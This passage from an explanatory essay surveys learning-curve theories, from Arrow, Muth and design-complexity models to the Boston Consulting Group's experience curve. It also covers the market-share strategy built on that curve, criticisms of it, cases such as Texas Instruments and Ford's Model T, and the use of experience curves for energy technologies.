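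The shipyards had an unusually active way of sharing knowledge. Vice Admiral Vickery, vice-chairman of the commission that ran the programme, went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better. Argote and colleagues found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, which is consistent with their having learned methods from the earlier ones. Once a yard was in production, however, it seemed to gain nothing further from the others' experience. On that evidence, an analyst should use the other yards' output to set a new yard's starting level, and the yard's own output to predict its later progress.

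A firm can find it hard to copy its own success even when it tries. The tyre-cord manufacturer had run one production line as a kind of laboratory, which reliably produced the useful type of improvement project. According to Lapré, its attempts to repeat this in other plants fell short because they lacked management support and the mix of expertise needed to solve problems that involved several departments.

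Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured spillovers between competing firms in a 1994 study of computer memory chips. They covered seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of about 20 percent. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm's making one, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. Its effective experience can be written as

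E = own output + ⅓ · other firms' output

Although another firm's chip adds only a third as much experience as one of a firm's own, other firms together usually make far more chips than any one firm does. A firm with 10 percent of cumulative industry output would get 10 units of experience from its own production and 30 from the other 90 percent. Only a firm with more than a quarter of the industry's output would get most of its experience from its own production. A curve based on a small producer's own output would therefore leave out most of the production that the firm had learned from, while one based on industry output would not show the advantage of the largest producers.

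Irwin and Klenow had data on prices and shipments but not costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from a model of how the firms competed. The spillover may also come indirectly, through equipment suppliers. Chipmakers buy from many of the same suppliers, and a supplier that improves its machines after hearing from one customer will sell the better machines to all of them. In that case, the other firms' output would be a proxy for the equipment makers' experience, and a chipmaker that built its own machines could not count on the same benefit.

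Experience passed less easily between generations of chip than between firms. Irwin and Klenow found only weak evidence that making one generation lowered the cost of making the next. A firm's total past output of memory chips was therefore a poor guide to its starting cost for a new chip.

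## Theories that explain why the curve has its shape

Wright chose the power law because it made calculation easy, and later analysts kept it because it fitted their data. But a good fit to past data is no reason to expect the next doubling of output to have the same effect as the last. It also doesn't explain why one product follows a 70 percent curve and another a 90 percent curve. Chunking offers an explanation for one person practising one task, but it is harder to apply to a factory, which has no single memory in which to store the chunks.

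### Arrow and the Horndal steelworks

By the 1950s, economists had concluded that more machinery alone could not explain two centuries of growth, and attributed the rest to technological progress. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, notes that their models simply assumed that technology improved with time. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Kenneth Arrow objected that such trend projections were "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave governments nothing to act on. He proposed instead that experience caused technological progress.

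Arrow's evidence came from Wright's curve for airframes and Erik Lundberg's report on the Horndal steelworks, where output per worker hour rose by about a third between 1935 and 1950 without significant new investment. Arrow thought only learning from experience could explain the increase at Horndal.

Others have since explained Horndal's progress differently. Genberg credited it to minor alterations to the equipment, changes in organisation and harder work, according to Hendel and Spiegel (2014) in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*. Explanations also differ for a textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, which improved in much the same way between 1835 and 1856. David credited experience, Lazonick and Brush credited better relations between managers and workers, and Bessen credited a switch to more experienced workers.

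Hendel and Spiegel had much better records for a modern steel mill. It made a single product in the same furnace around the clock, and few workers quit. Daily output still doubled in about 12 years. They attributed 15 percent of the increase to investment and 18 percent to an incentive scheme, which left productivity growth of about 3 percent a year unexplained. The managers credited small experiments, such as trying different ways to feed scrap into the furnace. Hendel and Spiegel had no direct evidence for this, but output rose gradually rather than in jumps, which is consistent with many small changes. The Horndal effect therefore seems to be real, but it may come from experimentation rather than repetition.

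Arrow himself doubted that repetition teaches much. He had concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems. A new machine changes the workplace and brings new problems with it, so he measured experience by cumulative gross investment (all the machines ever built) instead of cumulative output. In his model, machine number G needs this much labour for a given output:

L(G) = b · G^(−n)

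Here b is a constant and n sets the speed of learning. If n is one third, as in Wright's data, machine number 2,000 needs 79 percent as much labour as machine number 1,000. The labour requirement of machine number 1,000 stays fixed for as long as it runs.

Arrow's model cannot produce the Horndal effect because it assumes that all learning is built into new equipment. In the model, a plant that buys no new machines never reduces its labour per unit. Horndal supports Arrow's general idea that experience matters, but it is evidence against this assumption.

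The model also implies that private firms invest too little. A firm that buys a machine adds to the experience that makes all later machines better, but other firms get most of that benefit. For instance, a machine might cost 100 dollars, earn its owner 95 and save other firms 20. No firm would buy it, although the economy would gain 15. Governments therefore have a reason to subsidise investment.

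The size of the subsidy depends on how far experience spreads beyond the firm that gains it. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, point out that the benefits of learning in Arrow's model are purely external, whereas Rosen later analysed the opposite case, in which a firm keeps them all. The studies of pizza stores and memory chips suggest that most industries lie between the two.

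Arrow's idea became part of growth theory, where the size of n matters a great deal. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, sets out a version in which technology improves as the nth power of the economy's capital. In steady growth, output per worker rises at the same rate as technology, g. If the labour force grows at rate m, total capital grows at g + m, so

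g = n · (g + m), which gives g = n · m / (1 − n)

If n is one third and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 0.5 percent a year. If the labour force stops growing, so does output per worker. In his 1986 model, Paul Romer set n at 1. Growth can then continue with a constant labour force, and a policy that encourages investment can raise the growth rate permanently.

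Data on ships and airframes suggest that n is roughly one third or less within a firm. Groth guesses that spillovers could at most double this, and so thinks n is unlikely to exceed about two thirds. This estimate favours Arrow's version over Romer's.

Arrow's smooth curve also does not allow for sudden breakthroughs. Robert Solow added them in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, where innovations arrive at random and each one reduces the labour required. Neither Arrow nor Solow explained why learning should follow a power law.

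### Muth's search for cheaper techniques

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, argued that existing theories either disagreed with the evidence or assumed "precisely what they attempt to explain". In his own theory, a firm tries techniques at random from a fixed population and keeps the cheapest it has found. *Stochastic model of applied research* (1976) had already described applied research as a search of this kind, with basic research finding better populations to search.

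The result depends on how rare the very cheap techniques are. Measure cost so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, and let the chance that a random technique costs less than c be c^k. The chance that n techniques all cost more than c is then

(1 − c^k)^n

To find the typical best cost after n trials, set this chance equal to one half and solve for c:

c = (1 − 2^(−1/n))^(1/k) ≈ (0.693 / n)^(1/k)

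The approximation holds when n is large. Only n^(−1/k) changes with n, so the best cost follows a power law in the number of trials, and each doubling of trials multiplies that cost by 2^(−1/k). If k is 3, this factor is 0.794, very close to the 80 percent curve. The chance needs to follow c^k only when c is near zero, because after many trials the firm is comparing only very cheap techniques.

A power law appears because each success lowers the cost by the same percentage on average, and successes become rarer by a constant factor each time the cost falls by that percentage. With k at 3, a firm whose cost is 0.5 improves on it in one trial out of 8 on average, while a firm whose cost is 0.1 needs 1,000 trials on average. A successful trial lowers the cost by a quarter on average, whatever the cost was before. After a fall of exactly a quarter, the next success takes about 2.4 times as many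 trials on average.

Muth's theory also fits some departures from a straight line. With k at 3, the first four doublings of the number of trials successively reduce the average best cost to 86, 83, 81 and 80 percent of its previous value, so improvement starts slowly and then approaches the power law. This curve is very close to Stanford-B with B at two thirds. If even the cheapest technique costs something, the curve eventually levels off. Progress is also irregular, since a firm may have a large success after a long run of failures.

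The theory gives no reason for k to be 3. Analysts can calculate k from the slope of a cost curve, but then k cannot explain that slope. The simplest assumption, that all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, makes k equal to 1 and gives a 50 percent curve, which is much steeper than most factories' curves. An 80 percent curve requires cheap techniques to be very scarce, with only one in a thousand costing less than a tenth of the maximum.

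Muth's model assumes the form c^k. Jones (2022) studied a related problem, in which new ideas are draws from a distribution and the best one determines productivity. How fast the best draw improves depends on the shape of the distribution's tail and the number of draws. Even when exceptionally good ideas are very rare, productivity can grow exponentially if researchers combine existing ideas and the number of possible combinations grows very rapidly. So a firm that combines its earlier discoveries may not follow Muth's curve.

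It's also unclear why the number of trials should rise with output, since a factory doesn't test a new technique on every airplane. If its engineers ran ten experiments a month regardless of production, cost would follow a power law in the number of months. At a steady production rate, this would look the same as a power law in cumulative output. But if output doubled every year, cost plotted against cumulative output would flatten on logarithmic axes.

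One reply is that firms work harder on products they expect to make in large numbers. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes Sinclair and colleagues' study of a chemical producer, in which the link between experience and cost was tightest for products that had their own research projects. Past output affected how much the firm could gain from further research, so the products with the most experience tended to get the most research. This explains why output might track the number of trials, but only where managers allocate research this way. The paper also cites technologies that improved substantially before anyone sold them, when production experience was negligible.

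A straight line does not show that anyone was searching, because one also appears whenever cost falls and cumulative output grows at constant yearly rates. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) credit Devendra Sahal with this result in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*.

A further difficulty with random search is that it predicts improvement for everyone who keeps trying. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined repeated failures by grant applicants, company founders and terrorist groups. Among those who eventually succeeded, the time between attempts shortened according to a power law, while the others showed no such pattern. The researchers propose instead a model in which people who draw on too few of their past attempts do not improve at all. The study did not cover factories, but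 its findings may help explain why some producers learn so much less than others.

### Why connected designs improve more slowly

Real products have many parts, and changing one often means changing others. Auerswald and colleagues included this in a simulation of factory learning, an approach they called production recipes. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) simplified the simulation enough to solve it mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*.

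In their model, changing any part affects d parts, including the part itself. An engineer picks a part at random, draws new costs for the d affected parts, and keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before. The probability that a single part's new cost is below c is proportional to c^γ, so γ (gamma) plays the same role as Muth's k.

When d parts have to change together, a cheap result requires all of them to come out cheap at once. The chance of that is the product of d separate chances, so it is proportional to C^(γd), where C is the current combined cost. A successful change lowers the cost by some fraction of C. Multiplying the two gives the average fall per trial, which is proportional to C · C^(γd), and a cost that falls at this rate follows

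C(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

after many trials, where t is the number of trials. This is Muth's result with k replaced by γd.

The table shows how long the waits become when every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so that γ is 1:

| Parts that change together (d) | Average trials per success when each part costs 0.1 | Average trials per success when each part costs 0.05 | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
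| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 71% |
| 3 | 222 | 1,778 | 79% |

When the cost halves, the wait for the next improvement doubles for a single part but becomes eight times as long for three connected parts. This suggests that the 80 percent curve may arise because cheap techniques for each part are quite common but cheap combinations are scarce.

The final slope depends on how a product's parts affect each other, not on how many there are. A machine with 1,000 independent parts eventually improves along the same slope as one with ten, though it takes longer to settle onto it. A single part that depends on others can slow the whole product's improvement. For example, suppose an electric drill's battery and casing can each change alone, but its motor cannot change without them. The battery and casing could each follow a 50 percent curve. The motor improves only when all three parts come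 out cheaper together, so it follows a 79 percent curve. Eventually the motor makes up nearly all of the drill's cost, so the drill follows the motor's curve.

McNerney and colleagues call the part of a product that improves most slowly a bottleneck. If there is only one bottleneck, the product's cost stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. If several parts are equally slow, their separate drops average out and the total cost falls more steadily. Muth's theory also allows irregular progress, but it cannot predict which products will progress more irregularly.

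The practical advice is to simplify a design so that later improvements come faster. But an analyst needs both γ and d to predict the slope, and neither is easy to measure. Engineers can use a grid called a design structure matrix to record which parts affect which others, but the value of d depends on whether the grid lists whole systems, such as "fuel" and "electrical", or individual components. Nobody has a good independent measure of γ, so a slow curve could result from either a connected design or parts that are hard to improve. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's developers, told MIT News that the model was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different designs. That makes sense, because γ should be about the same for such technologies.

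Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, carried out what they describe as the first empirical test. They compared 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. Only one of these apparently had a published design structure matrix, so they used patents instead. After reading 60 patents, they chose six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear when inventors describe one part interfering with another, and counted them in each technology's patents. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count.

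This supports the general idea, but the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in improvement rates. The words may also reflect problems unrelated to connected parts. The test used improvement per year, following an extended model that Basnet and Magee had presented in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), so it did not check whether the slope against cumulative output or the number of trials equals 1/(γd).

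The model also leaves out most of what engineers know. In the model, engineers try changes at random, learn nothing from failures and never alter which parts depend on which. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. They propose checking whether the slope changes when a redesign makes a product's parts more or less dependent on each other, which would be a more direct test than comparing unrelated technologies.

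### Learning to make better decisions

Jovanovic and Nyarko start from someone who has to make a decision without knowing the best choice, such as how fast to run a production line. The best speed varies a little from day to day around an average that the manager does not know. Each day's result gives the manager more information about the average, so the choices improve. If v is the day-to-day variance and u is the variance of the manager's initial uncertainty, the remaining uncertainty after t days is

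v · u / (v + t · u)

When v and u are equal, a tenth of the initial uncertainty remains after 9 days and a hundredth after 99. Productivity approaches a ceiling along the same kind of curve that Thurstone fitted to typing speed. Under the plain power law, by contrast, cost keeps falling towards zero.

When the model includes only one decision, learning ends too soon to match some of the evidence. Surgeons in one of Jovanovic and Nyarko's data sets were still improving after hundreds of operations. Jovanovic and Nyarko therefore let a job consist of several tasks and multiplied the tasks' efficiencies together. If a job has ten tasks and each is 90 percent efficient, the whole job is only 35 percent efficient. For the whole job to be 90 percent efficient, each task has to be about 99 percent efficient.

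More complex jobs therefore take longer to learn but offer larger gains. Complexity slows learning for a different reason than in the design model, because the tasks do not have to improve together. The theory also predicts that people who start out equal will become unequal, because some get better information by chance. Across 12 learning processes, Jovanovic and Nyarko found that complexity, large gains, slow learning and inequality tended to go together. But they estimated complexity by fitting the model to the learning curves, so this finding is not an independent test of the theory.

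### Where each theory places the knowledge

| Theory | Holder of the knowledge | What it implies for a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | New machines, which benefit from the whole economy's experience | A factory that buys no equipment stops improving |
| Muth | The firm's cheapest technique so far | New staff can use the technique at once |
| McNerney and colleagues | The design of the product or process | Redesigning the product can change the slope |
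| Jovanovic and Nyarko | Whoever makes the decisions, whether a worker, a manager or a purchasing officer | Replacing that person loses knowledge unless someone passes it on |

The second shift at the car plant started with fewer defects than the first, which fits the idea that the knowledge lay in techniques or in the design of the process. But the two search models do not easily explain why the costs of Benkard's airliners rose after production slowed, because they assume that a firm always keeps its cheapest technique. They would need to allow a firm to lose a technique, for instance when the only people who know how to carry it out leave.

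## The experience curve as a claim about all of a firm's costs

In the mid-1960s the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took the curve that factories used for labour hours and applied it to all of a company's costs. BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, concluded that the company that has made the most units of a product should have the lowest costs, and that its rivals will struggle to catch up.

### How the term came about

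Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* (1973) traces the idea to a client in a process industry. The client had been cutting costs for years but was still only a marginal competitor, and profits in the industry rose with market share. BCG guessed that the client was following its larger rivals down a learning curve.

Later BCG found that the costs of parts for black-and-white and colour televisions were falling at very different rates, although the same workers made both in the same factory. A cost curve could explain this too. Suppose the factory had made 10 million black-and-white parts and 100,000 colour parts, and made another 100,000 of each. On an 80 percent curve, colour parts would become 20 percent cheaper and black-and-white parts only about 0.3 percent cheaper.

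Evidence from semiconductors convinced Henderson. BCG plotted prices from the Electronic Industries Association against the total number of units the industry had made. Some prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily by about 25 percent each time that number doubled. Others stayed level for years in nominal dollars and then began a long, steep fall. Henderson called the steady pattern the experience curve and dated it to 1966.

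Other accounts differ on the details. Walter Kiechel's history *The Lords of Strategy* names the television client as General Instruments and says that BCG drew on Hirschmann's article about the learning curve. BCG's own 2013 retrospective begins with a cost analysis for a semiconductor manufacturer. The kind of data matters more than the client's identity. The semiconductor figures were prices for a whole industry, but BCG was soon using the curve to compare the costs of individual firms.

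### What Henderson added to the older curve

Henderson applied the learning curve only to direct labour, which he said usually fell by 10 to 15 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. The experience curve also covered research, sales, advertising, overhead and every other cost of getting the product to the customer. In 1968 he put the fall in these combined costs at "consistently 20-30%" per doubling, after adjusting for inflation. Thompson quotes the further claim that this decline "goes on in time without limit".

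Counting all costs keeps a firm from seeming to improve when it has only moved its spending from labour to machines. However, C. Grant Robinson (1982) explains in *Experience curves as a planning tool* that the experience curve strictly holds only for value added, which is the cost left after subtracting bought-in materials, components and energy. The product's total cost therefore falls by a smaller percentage, unless suppliers' prices fall as well.

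Henderson's range of 20 to 30 percent was also too narrow. The consultancy Strategos reports that Pankaj Ghemawat, a business professor, compiled 97 academic studies and found slopes from 60 to 90 percent. The average slope was about 85 percent, which means a fall of about 15 percent, below Henderson's range.

Henderson wrote in 1973 that the effect was so universal that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". This left little room for contrary evidence, because a company whose costs did not fall would count as badly run rather than as a counterexample. He admitted in the same essay that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

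Thompson says BCG "branded" the experience curve, and the charge that BCG merely renamed an older curve is largely fair when applied to the name and the formula. Boeing and the Martin company had already used the name for labour hours. Hirschmann listed "experience curve" among eight alternative names in 1964, and counted the work of specialists who look for technical improvements as part of the learning. Wright had discussed material and overhead costs in 1936. Henderson therefore described the learning curve more narrowly than the existing literature did.

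BCG's main addition was to use the curve to compare competitors. Ghemawat (2002), in *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective*, writes that most of BCG's business depended directly or indirectly on this one concept. He also repeats a description of the firm's work, attributed to Henderson, as "the business of selling powerful oversimplifications".

### The argument for buying market share

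The strategy that BCG drew from the curve has four steps:

1. A firm's cost per unit falls as its own cumulative output grows.
2. Competing firms move down the same curve.
3. The firm with the largest market share builds up output fastest, so it comes to have the lowest cost and, at the market price, the highest profit.
4. Share is cheapest to win while the market is young, so a firm should start with a low price, even one below its cost.

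Suppose two firms make the same electric motor on an 80 percent curve. The leader has made 3 million and the follower 1 million. The leader's cost, as a share of the follower's, is

3^(−0.322) = 0.70

If the follower's motor costs $10, the leader's costs about $7, or 30 percent less. The follower's cost is 42 percent higher than the leader's, so it is easy to overstate the leader's advantage as 40 percent. At a price of $11, the leader earns $4 on each motor and the follower $1. If the leader cuts the price to $9, it still earns $2, and the follower loses $1.

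The follower's chance of catching up depends on the age of the market. If annual sales have settled at 200,000 motors and the follower somehow captures 60 percent of them, it gains 40,000 motors a year on the leader and needs 50 years to catch up. But if the leader had made only 3,000 motors and the follower 1,000, and the market was about to buy 20,000 more, the follower could take 60 percent of those sales and lead by 13,000 motors to 11,000.

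According to Kroll and Hannan's *The Experience Curve's Role in Strategic Planning*, Henderson also proposed that a stable competitive industry never has more than three significant competitors, and that the largest has at most four times the market share of the smallest. On an 80 percent curve, a firm with four times the cumulative output of a rival has costs 36 percent lower. By this reasoning, investors in any firm outside the top two should sell early.

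Pricing below cost is an investment in later profits. Suppose a firm has made 1,000 units, its next unit will cost $10, and it sets the price at $8. On an 80 percent curve, the firm loses about $850 on the next 1,000 units, while its unit cost falls to $8. It then earns about $1,840 on the following 2,000 units if the price is still $8. If a rival has forced the price down to $7, the firm makes a small loss on those 2,000 units instead.

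Texas Instruments adopted this kind of pricing with BCG's help in the late 1960s. Morris Chang, who ran its integrated-circuit business, later recalled that the company cut its prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it. The toolmaker Black & Decker halved the price of its quarter-inch drill between 1963 and 1970. One of its executives, Francis Lucier, told Kiechel that the company was pricing a product "for what it was going to be".

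Black & Decker's success is weaker evidence for the curve than it looks. Before it met BCG, the company had found that a circular saw that sold about 50,000 units a year at $30 to $35 sold 600,000 at $19.95. Making twelve times as many saws would probably lower the unit cost through economies of scale, even if the firm had learned nothing from past production.

Low prices can also deter rivals. Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980) describes how Texas Instruments announced a price for memory chips two years before it would deliver them. Bowmar and then Motorola announced lower prices. Texas Instruments responded with a price half of Motorola's, and the others dropped out before anyone had made a major investment. They gave up because they believed Texas Instruments would reach that cost, even though it did not yet have the experience.

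### When prices follow costs and when they part

Because BCG often could not get competitors' cost figures, it used prices instead. This works only while prices and costs fall together. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed, V. Price Stability* (1974), Henderson gives crushed limestone and integrated circuits as products whose prices followed costs. The prices of gas ranges and the plastic polyvinyl chloride barely moved for a long time and then dropped.

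The market leader keeps the price level while its costs fall, and the price drops in the shakeout. BCG called the high price an umbrella because it shelters less efficient firms. New entrants have little cumulative output, so they double it quickly, and eventually one of them can cut its price and still make a profit. According to Henderson, the price drop usually follows an aggressive entry, a period when newcomers take all of the market's growth, or a recession that leaves factories idle.

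The table shows a product going through such a cycle. The producer keeps a constant share of the industry's output, and its costs follow an 80 percent curve throughout.

| Industry's cumulative output | Producer's unit cost ($) | Market price ($) | Price as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | |
| 2 | 80 | 85.5 | 95% |
| 4 | 64 | 81.2 | 95% |
| 8 | 51.2 | 77.2 | 95% |
| 16 | 41.0 | 73.3 | 95% |
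| 32 | 32.8 | 44.0 | 60% |
| 64 | 26.2 | 35.2 | 80% |

A line through the first and last prices has a slope of about 86 percent, so an analyst would not find the 80 percent slope of the costs even with prices for the whole cycle.

A price break in one product can also spread to another. Robinson notes that the prices of germanium and silicon diodes broke at about the same time because buyers could often use either. After the shakeout, a different firm often leads the market. Henderson blamed the old leader for keeping its price too high. He may have been right, but this also means that the most experienced firms regularly lost their lead to firms with less experience.

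BCG did have cost figures for one industry, steam turbine generators, because antitrust litigation had made the records of three American manufacturers public. According to Robinson, General Electric had the largest market share and the lowest cost per megawatt at any given date, followed by Westinghouse and then Allis-Chalmers. Their profits ranked in the same order.

These are costs of individual firms, so they bear directly on the argument, unlike semiconductor prices. But they cannot show that experience caused the differences, because General Electric also made the most generators each year. When market shares stay constant for a long time, a firm that makes three times as much as its rival each year ends up with about three times the cumulative output, so economies of scale would explain the ranking equally well.

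### How much of the leader's advantage is its own

The leader's 30 percent cost advantage in the motor example depends on each firm learning only from its own production. If each also learns a third as much from a rival's unit as from one of its own, as Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips, the leader's 3 million motors count as 3.33 million and the follower's 1 million as 2 million. The leader's cost advantage then shrinks to 15 percent.

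This produces two different slopes in the same industry. Whenever both firms double their output, each firm's cost still falls by 20 percent, so the industry's history shows an 80 percent curve. But a line through the two firms' costs on a single date has a slope of about 90 percent. An analyst who used the historical slope to estimate a rival's costs would estimate a cost gap twice as large as the real one.

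George Day and David Montgomery (1983), in *Diagnosing the Experience Curve*, distinguished several kinds of experience curve for different strategic questions, such as comparing competitors' costs or forecasting an industry's prices. They thought the curve could be useful, but that companies had often drawn misleading conclusions from it because it combines the effects of learning, scale and technology.

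Scale alone can produce what looks like an experience curve. Robinson gives a typical rule for process plants, in which doubling a plant's capacity multiplies the cost of building it by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, so the capital cost per unit of capacity falls to 81 percent of its previous level. A company that built a plant twice as large each time its cumulative output doubled would therefore show an 81 percent curve for capital cost even if it had learned nothing. *Experience, Learning, and Returns to Scale* (2014) identifies this as a general fault of the usual estimates, which leave out scale and so attribute its effect to experience.

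The distinction matters to a rival that wants to catch up, because it can build a large plant if it has the money but cannot quickly acquire ten years of practice. Kiechel recounts that on a petrochemical project in the late 1960s, BCG found that bigger plants were the main reason for lower costs. In paper and textiles, its consultants saw no link between market share and cost, because a competitor could match the largest firms' costs by buying one efficient machine.

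New technology can help a latecomer even more. In the motor example, a process that cut the follower's cost by 40 percent, to $6, would put it below the leader's $7, even though the follower had made only a third as many motors. Kroll and Hannan show such an entrant on its own lower curve, which contradicts the assumption that all competitors share one curve.

Even a firm with a real lead in experience may gain little more from it once a product is mature. Hall and Howell (1985), in *The experience curve from the economist's perspective*, concluded that a plant exhausts the benefits of learning by doing relatively early. Cumulative output also takes longer to double when growth is slow. Kroll and Hannan compare optical fibres, whose cumulative output was then doubling in two years, with vacuum cleaners, whose cumulative output took twenty years to double, although both followed about the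 same curve. On an 80 percent curve, costs would fall by about 11 percent a year for the fibres and 1 percent for the vacuum cleaners.

A firm also has to decide which products' output to count. British motorcycle makers stopped making their smaller models, which at first saved them money on research and development. But the small motorcycles shared many parts and processes with the large ones, so dropping them also removed much of the output on which the makers' costs depended. A curve for large motorcycles alone would not have shown this danger. Kroll and Hannan report that the makers eventually lost their cost leadership.

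William Alberts made a more basic objection in *The Experience Curve Doctrine Reconsidered* (1989). He argued that costs fall because people innovate and firms operate on a larger scale, and that accumulated experience does not lower costs by itself. If Alberts is right, extra market share reduces a firm's costs only where it leads to more innovation or larger operations. A firm could pursue either directly, without first paying for market share.

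### Whether market share brought profits

Firms with large market shares tend to be more profitable. Kroll and Hannan cite the PIMS study (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which a market share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a pre-tax return on investment about 5 points higher. BCG's supporters took this as confirmation of the experience curve. But a better product could raise both share and profit, and a large firm may earn more because of higher prices rather than lower costs.

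Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022), in *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*, used data on 244 American companies from 2000 to 2013 to compare three reasons why market share might be linked to profit, which were market power, perceived quality and operating efficiency. A larger share of the market's revenue predicted higher profit the following year, and the three factors together explained 77 percent of this link. Market power accounted for 63 percent of the explained part, perceived quality for 34 percent and efficiency for less than 3 percent.

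Two other results count against BCG's argument. Market share measured in units did not predict profit, although firms gain production experience by making units. And among firms that were "buying" share, a larger share was associated with lower profit.

The study tests the experience curve only indirectly, because it measured efficiency from a whole company's operating expenses and sales rather than from the unit cost of one product. The average company was also 45 years old, so most had probably passed the early doublings in which BCG expected the largest gains. Bhattacharya and colleagues found efficiency benefits under some conditions, but an advantage that was so weak among large, established companies cannot be the usual reason why market leaders earn more.

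The strategy is riskiest when several firms adopt it at once, since only one can have the largest share. Bowmar, an early maker of pocket calculators, matched Texas Instruments' price cuts when growth slowed in 1974, and filed for bankruptcy protection the next year. It had 12 percent of American calculator sales by volume, and Texas Instruments had 33 percent. Bowmar mostly assembled parts and had bought chips from Texas Instruments, so much of its cost did not depend on its own experience.

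The winner may not gain much either. In 1972 DuPont decided to invest $410 million over seven years to pre-empt its competitors in titanium dioxide, a white pigment. By 1979 the industry was using only 64 percent of its capacity, down from 88 percent, and DuPont's return on sales had halved from 7.5 percent. Texas Instruments later tried low prices and high volume again with a home computer, and lost $400 million on it in two quarters of 1983.

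### Ford's Model T

Ford built more than 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927 and cut the price from $850 to as little as $260, but its high cumulative output did not protect it. In *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974), William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used Ford's history to argue that pursuing lower costs can make a company unable to change.

Ford had standardised the car and invested heavily in production equipment. This lowered the cost of each Model T but made it more expensive to switch to anything else. In the 1920s buyers wanted more variety and closed bodies, which General Motors was ready to supply. Ford had to stop production for months in 1927 to prepare for its next car, the Model A, and it lost its lead in the industry to General Motors.

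Ford had become experienced at making a car that fewer people wanted. The strategy had made Ford the dominant carmaker for years, so it was not necessarily a mistake from the start, but the case shows that a cost curve cannot predict how long demand for the product will last. Kroll and Hannan mention a similar difficulty for makers of mechanical adding machines, some of which went out of business when electronic calculators arrived.

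### What the defenders answered

By the early 1980s the experience curve was going through what Henderson (1984), in *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve*, called a "crisis of confidence". Henderson blamed managers for misunderstanding and misapplying it, and wrongly maintained that its basic validity was unchallenged. Lofthouse (1974), in *Cumulated Output and Cost Behaviour*, had called the argument for maximising market share "of doubtful validity" ten years earlier.

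Kiechel defends the curve more carefully. He accepts that critics found limits to how far companies could rely on it, but says that none of them disputes that it exists or that it can make managers keep cutting costs. This is a reasonable defence of the curve as a description and as a target, but not of the advice to buy market share, which also requires the leader's cost advantage to be large and hard to copy.

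Misapplication explains some of the failures. Henderson had written in 1968 that costs would fall only under competent management, and a company that started a price war in a mature market was ignoring BCG's advice about timing. But a manager who followed the advice exactly could still pay too much for market share. In the motor example, the curve predicts a 30 percent cost advantage for the leader, but the leader will have only half of that if the follower can learn from the leader's motors.

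## Experience curves for whole technologies, above all in energy

BCG used the experience curve to compare firms, while energy analysts use it for whole technologies. For example, they plot the price of a solar module against the total number of modules ever sold worldwide. The formula is the same, but no single organisation does the learning. The horizontal axis combines the output of firms that may share suppliers and staff or have no connection, and some of them closed long ago.

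The average cost of a technology can therefore fall without any firm improving. Suppose an established company makes a pump for $10 and a newcomer makes the same pump for $6, and neither cost changes. Once the newcomer has 80 percent of the market, the average pump costs $6.80, or 32 percent less than before. Cumulative output has also grown, so the result looks like an experience curve. Wind turbines may be a partial example. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that Chinese turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones and have recently overtaken them in world market share. Some of the fall in the average price must come from that shift in market share.

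As in BCG's work, the vertical axis often shows price instead of cost, which can mislead even when the data cover a decade. The price of gas-fired combined-cycle power plants rose by 11 percent with each doubling of capacity between 1981 and 1991, then fell by 26 percent per doubling until 1997. *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2001) gives one possible explanation, that a few large sellers kept prices high in the first period. It also notes that the price of Brazilian ethanol, another popular example, moved partly with the price of oil.

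Governments use the curve to estimate how much they would have to spend on an expensive technology before it could compete without help, whereas Henderson's clients used it to judge whether market share was worth buying.

### From solar cells to climate models

In 1975 Maycock and Wakefield estimated a learning rate of 22 percent for American solar panels made between 1959 and 1974. They also reported 30 percent for pocket calculators. Work on learning curves for renewable energy picked up in the 1990s, partly at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. *Diffusion and Learning Curves of Renewable Energy Technologies* (Christiansson, 1995), written there, covered several technologies. *Endogenous Technological Change in Energy Systems Models* (Seebregts, Kram and colleagues, 1998) then compared experiences of using three large energy models that included learning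 curves.

Before that, most models had assumed that new technologies get cheaper every year. McDonald and Schrattenholzer explain that this assumption favours delay. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends mainly on total emissions over time, so the same target can be met in a model with later emission cuts, when the technology costs less. If solar power gets 5 percent cheaper each year whatever anyone does, a government that waits 14 years pays about half the price. But if the price falls only when people buy panels, and everybody waits, it will be just as high 14 years later.

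Learning curves also make the models much harder to solve. A technology that sells well becomes cheaper and then sells even better, so a model may contain several very different futures, each cheaper than any small variation on it. In practice, the same feedback can cause what the IEA calls technology lock-out, in which a promising technology stays expensive because its high price deters the buyers whose purchases would bring the price down.

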